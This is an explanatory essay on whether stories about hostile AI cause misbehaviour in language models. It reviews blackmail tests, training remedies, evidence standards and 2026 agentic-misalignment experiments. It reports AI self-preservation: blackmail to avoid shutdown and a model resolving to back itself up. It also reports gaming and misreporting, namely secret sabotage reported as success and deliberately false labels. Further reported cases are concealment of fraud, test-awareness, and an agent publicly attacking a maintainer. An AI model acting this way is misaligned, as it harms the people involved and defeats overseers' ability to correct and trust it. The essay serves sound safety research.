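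These models were far less capable than leading models, and the researchers had the resources to train each version only once. The tests asked the models to pick between two answers, which is very different from carrying out a long task with access to email. The later training was lighter than a large company's and dealt mainly with misuse by people, so the study may overstate how much of pretraining's influence survives in a commercial model.

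### The blackmail tests

The best-known example of a model behaving like a film villain comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 monitored email at an invented company, Summit Bridge. The model learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to expose the affair.

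Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical options when they had them. Anthropic knew of no cases of this misalignment in real use of its models. One of its alignment researchers later said that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

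Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of the blackmail and considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded blackmail.
- Training in other skills had produced it as a side effect.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model worked on its own with email tools. They also found that misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning, when it should have increased if that training was the cause. This is better evidence against the first explanation than the second, because they used only reinforcement learning exercises aimed at harmlessness, not the ones that teach skills such as coding.

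In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of Claude, though it misbehaved fairly often under its own name too. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character. Under another name, the model seems to have relied more on a general idea of how AIs act, but the test can't show where that idea came from.

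The researchers then trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. The stories were not about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with much less text by training Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations cut the average rate in three tests, including the blackmail one, from 22% to almost zero. Training on scenarios very like the tests, in which the AI simply behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in those scenarios also gave ethical reasons for what it did, the rate fell to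 about 3%. Explaining why an action is right therefore seems to help more than showing it, whether or not the explanation comes in a story.

A blackmail rate near zero can also be misleading. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios resembling the tests.

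### From a likely source to a headline

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. They did not test this, which would have required training a model without the science fiction. Anthropic also hedged in its announcement on X, writing "we believe" that the source was internet text portraying AI as evil (quoted in Vermes (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*). Some newspapers and websites left out this uncertainty. Leistner (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and The Next Web reported that Claude learned to blackmail from such stories.

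The experiments show that stories about well-behaved AI reduce blackmail, but this doesn't mean that stories about dangerous AI caused it, just as relief from a painkiller doesn't show that a lack of painkillers caused the headache. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about) offers two other explanations for the results. The model may have imitated human blackmailers, who are common in fiction. The test includes an affair and a deadline, which in a story would be there for a character to use. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive for power. In either case, enough good examples could have outweighed the original cause.

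Commenters on the essay replied that the results still count as evidence because they show that text of the kind used in pretraining affects behaviour even after ordinary safety training. They added that the best remedy for a problem need not act on its cause. This is a fair defence of the claim that pretraining matters, but it doesn't establish which part of the text is responsible. Researchers could find out by training one model without stories of hostile AI and another without stories of human blackmail, then giving both the same later training and the same test.

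Vermes complains that Anthropic is blaming the internet instead of itself. Even if science fiction is the source, the company chose the training text and built the model, and most of the writers had no idea that anyone would use their stories this way.

### Human words for what models do

Describing a model as a blackmailer that wants to survive is an argument by analogy with humans. A person who makes a threat to keep a job usually wants the job, so by analogy a model that makes a threat to avoid shutdown presumably wants to keep running. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research using such words often needs stronger evidence. They note that the same behaviour can come from unclear instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing tasks, or a real internal goal.

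In one study, models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when their instructions said to allow the shutdown. The study described this as self-preservation. Other researchers found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and from incentives to complete the task.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a particular test and how often. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects, such as misleading real people. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires changing the suspected cause and ruling out others. A blackmail rate of 65% is behavioural evidence. The tests don't establish that the model blackmailed someone because it wanted to survive or because of science fiction, since both are causal claims.

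Even behavioural evidence can be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues had AI judges score the same set of answers under slightly different rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The answers came from models that earlier researchers had trained on narrowly harmful material.

One objection is that waiting for proof can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, incident reports and outside testing. They criticise presenting uncertain findings as settled. This seems right, since people can decide to watch a model more closely without knowing whether it has a survival instinct.

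### The failures of summer 2026

If stories of hostile AI explained most misbehaviour, models would tend to fail the way fictional machines do. Experiments by Lynch and colleagues offer a chance to check this. The researchers put models from six companies into simulated jobs and deliberately searched for failures, so their figures do not show how often such failures happen in real work or which company's models are safest.

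| Simulated job | What a model did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Research at an AI company | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to and reported success | It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs |
| Closing down a start-up | Several models altered records to hide a payment to the founder | From 0 to 20 of 20 runs, depending on the model |
| Labelling another model's behaviour | Claude Mythos Preview gave false labels that protected refusals it approved of | 86% of attempts |
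| Assisting a safety team | Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee take a concealed safety problem to outsiders | No reliable count |

In the start-up case, a founder asks for help and the model clears away evidence of fraud. In the main example, GPT-5.5 never mentions that anything is wrong, although in other runs it noticed the fraud and refused. Excessive obedience explains this better than imitation of rebellious fictional AIs like Skynet.

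The labelling case includes something close to causal evidence. The model being judged had refused an instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Mythos Preview was told that this label would help to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, the figure fell to 17%, so the consequence clearly affected the label. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label only 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%. The companies that make these models probably use much of the same web text, so the large difference suggests that the preference came from later training. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers chose refusals on subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong preferences.

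In the safety team case, someone hides an important test result, a manager resigns and a folder disappears. The model gives a frightened junior employee the evidence and helps her word a message to outsiders. If this behavior comes from fiction, it comes from dramas about brave human insiders. That would fit the suggestion that models borrow from human characters as well as from fictional AIs.

Gemini's behaviour is closest to the rebel plot. When an operator in a related scenario told it to shut down in an orderly way, it wrote, "First, I need to back myself up." Stories of hostile AI are a plausible influence there. In 12 of the 20 runs at the imaginary AI company, Gemini said it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. There were too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test made any difference.

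### When a resemblance is not confirmation

People who see a model resist shutdown often conclude that stories about dangerous AI were right. But if the model learned the behaviour from those stories, its resistance is not independent evidence that they were right.

The more likely an AI model is to commit blackmail in a test because it is imitating stories, the weaker the blackmail is as evidence for a form of instrumental convergence, the claim that capable AI systems will resist shutdown whatever their goals. As an invented example, suppose someone gives this claim a 10% probability and expects a test to produce blackmail 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Seeing blackmail multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to about 31%. If imitating stories would be enough by itself to produce blackmail in half of such tests, the expected rates become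 90% and 60%. Seeing blackmail then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to about 14%.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories of AI seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about people than about language models. If models learn from these stories, some of their test results may reflect human storytelling more than what any intelligent machine would do.

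Blackmail by an AI model harms the victim just as much if the model is playing a part. Lynch and colleagues mention an incident outside testing, in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to make him change his mind. He had to deal with the article whether the agent was imitating a resentful human or pursuing its task too hard.

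The cause matters more for choosing a remedy and for predicting what later systems will do. Better training text should reduce imitation, but it may do little about a drive that comes from rewarding success. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* argues that a superintelligence could work out that power is useful without learning it from stories. If so, removing the stories would make today's models behave better without making a superintelligence safe. The claim would have much stronger support if a model that had never learned from such stories still resisted shutdown.

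### Whether people should write differently about AI

Some people conclude that those who warn about AI should stop, in case they bring about what they fear. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has heard this often. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training shapes a model more than pretraining does and uses a growing share of the computing power. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks. The model cheated more, but ordinary later training removed most of the effect.

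Their simplest argument is that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The study by Tice and colleagues supports this. It added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misaligned AI, roughly the length of 40,000 novels, which raised misaligned answers by six points on one set of questions. A novelist who gave up writing about killer robots would make no measurable difference, and readers would lose whatever the book might have taught them.

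Developers are in a much better position to act. They can leave some documents out, label stories as good or bad examples, or add better ones, and they can choose when in training the model sees them. Leaving out everything dangerous would be hard because human history is full of examples of the strong overpowering the weak, such as the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Adding good examples worked better than filtering in the study, and Finn (2026) argues for giving models better stories in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*. These stories need not avoid the danger, since many of the most effective documents describe an AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it.

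The case for care is stronger with transcripts of real models misbehaving and detailed accounts of how researchers catch them. The persona that Claude 4 picked up came from such material. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4 identified that it was being tested in less than 10% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in more than 80%, probably because Sonnet 4.5's training had included similar tests. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, argues in Transformer for filtering discussions of security measures out of training data, so that a misaligned model would have to work out for itself how to defeat them and might make mistakes that people could catch. Researchers can publish such material and mark it so that developers can exclude it from training.
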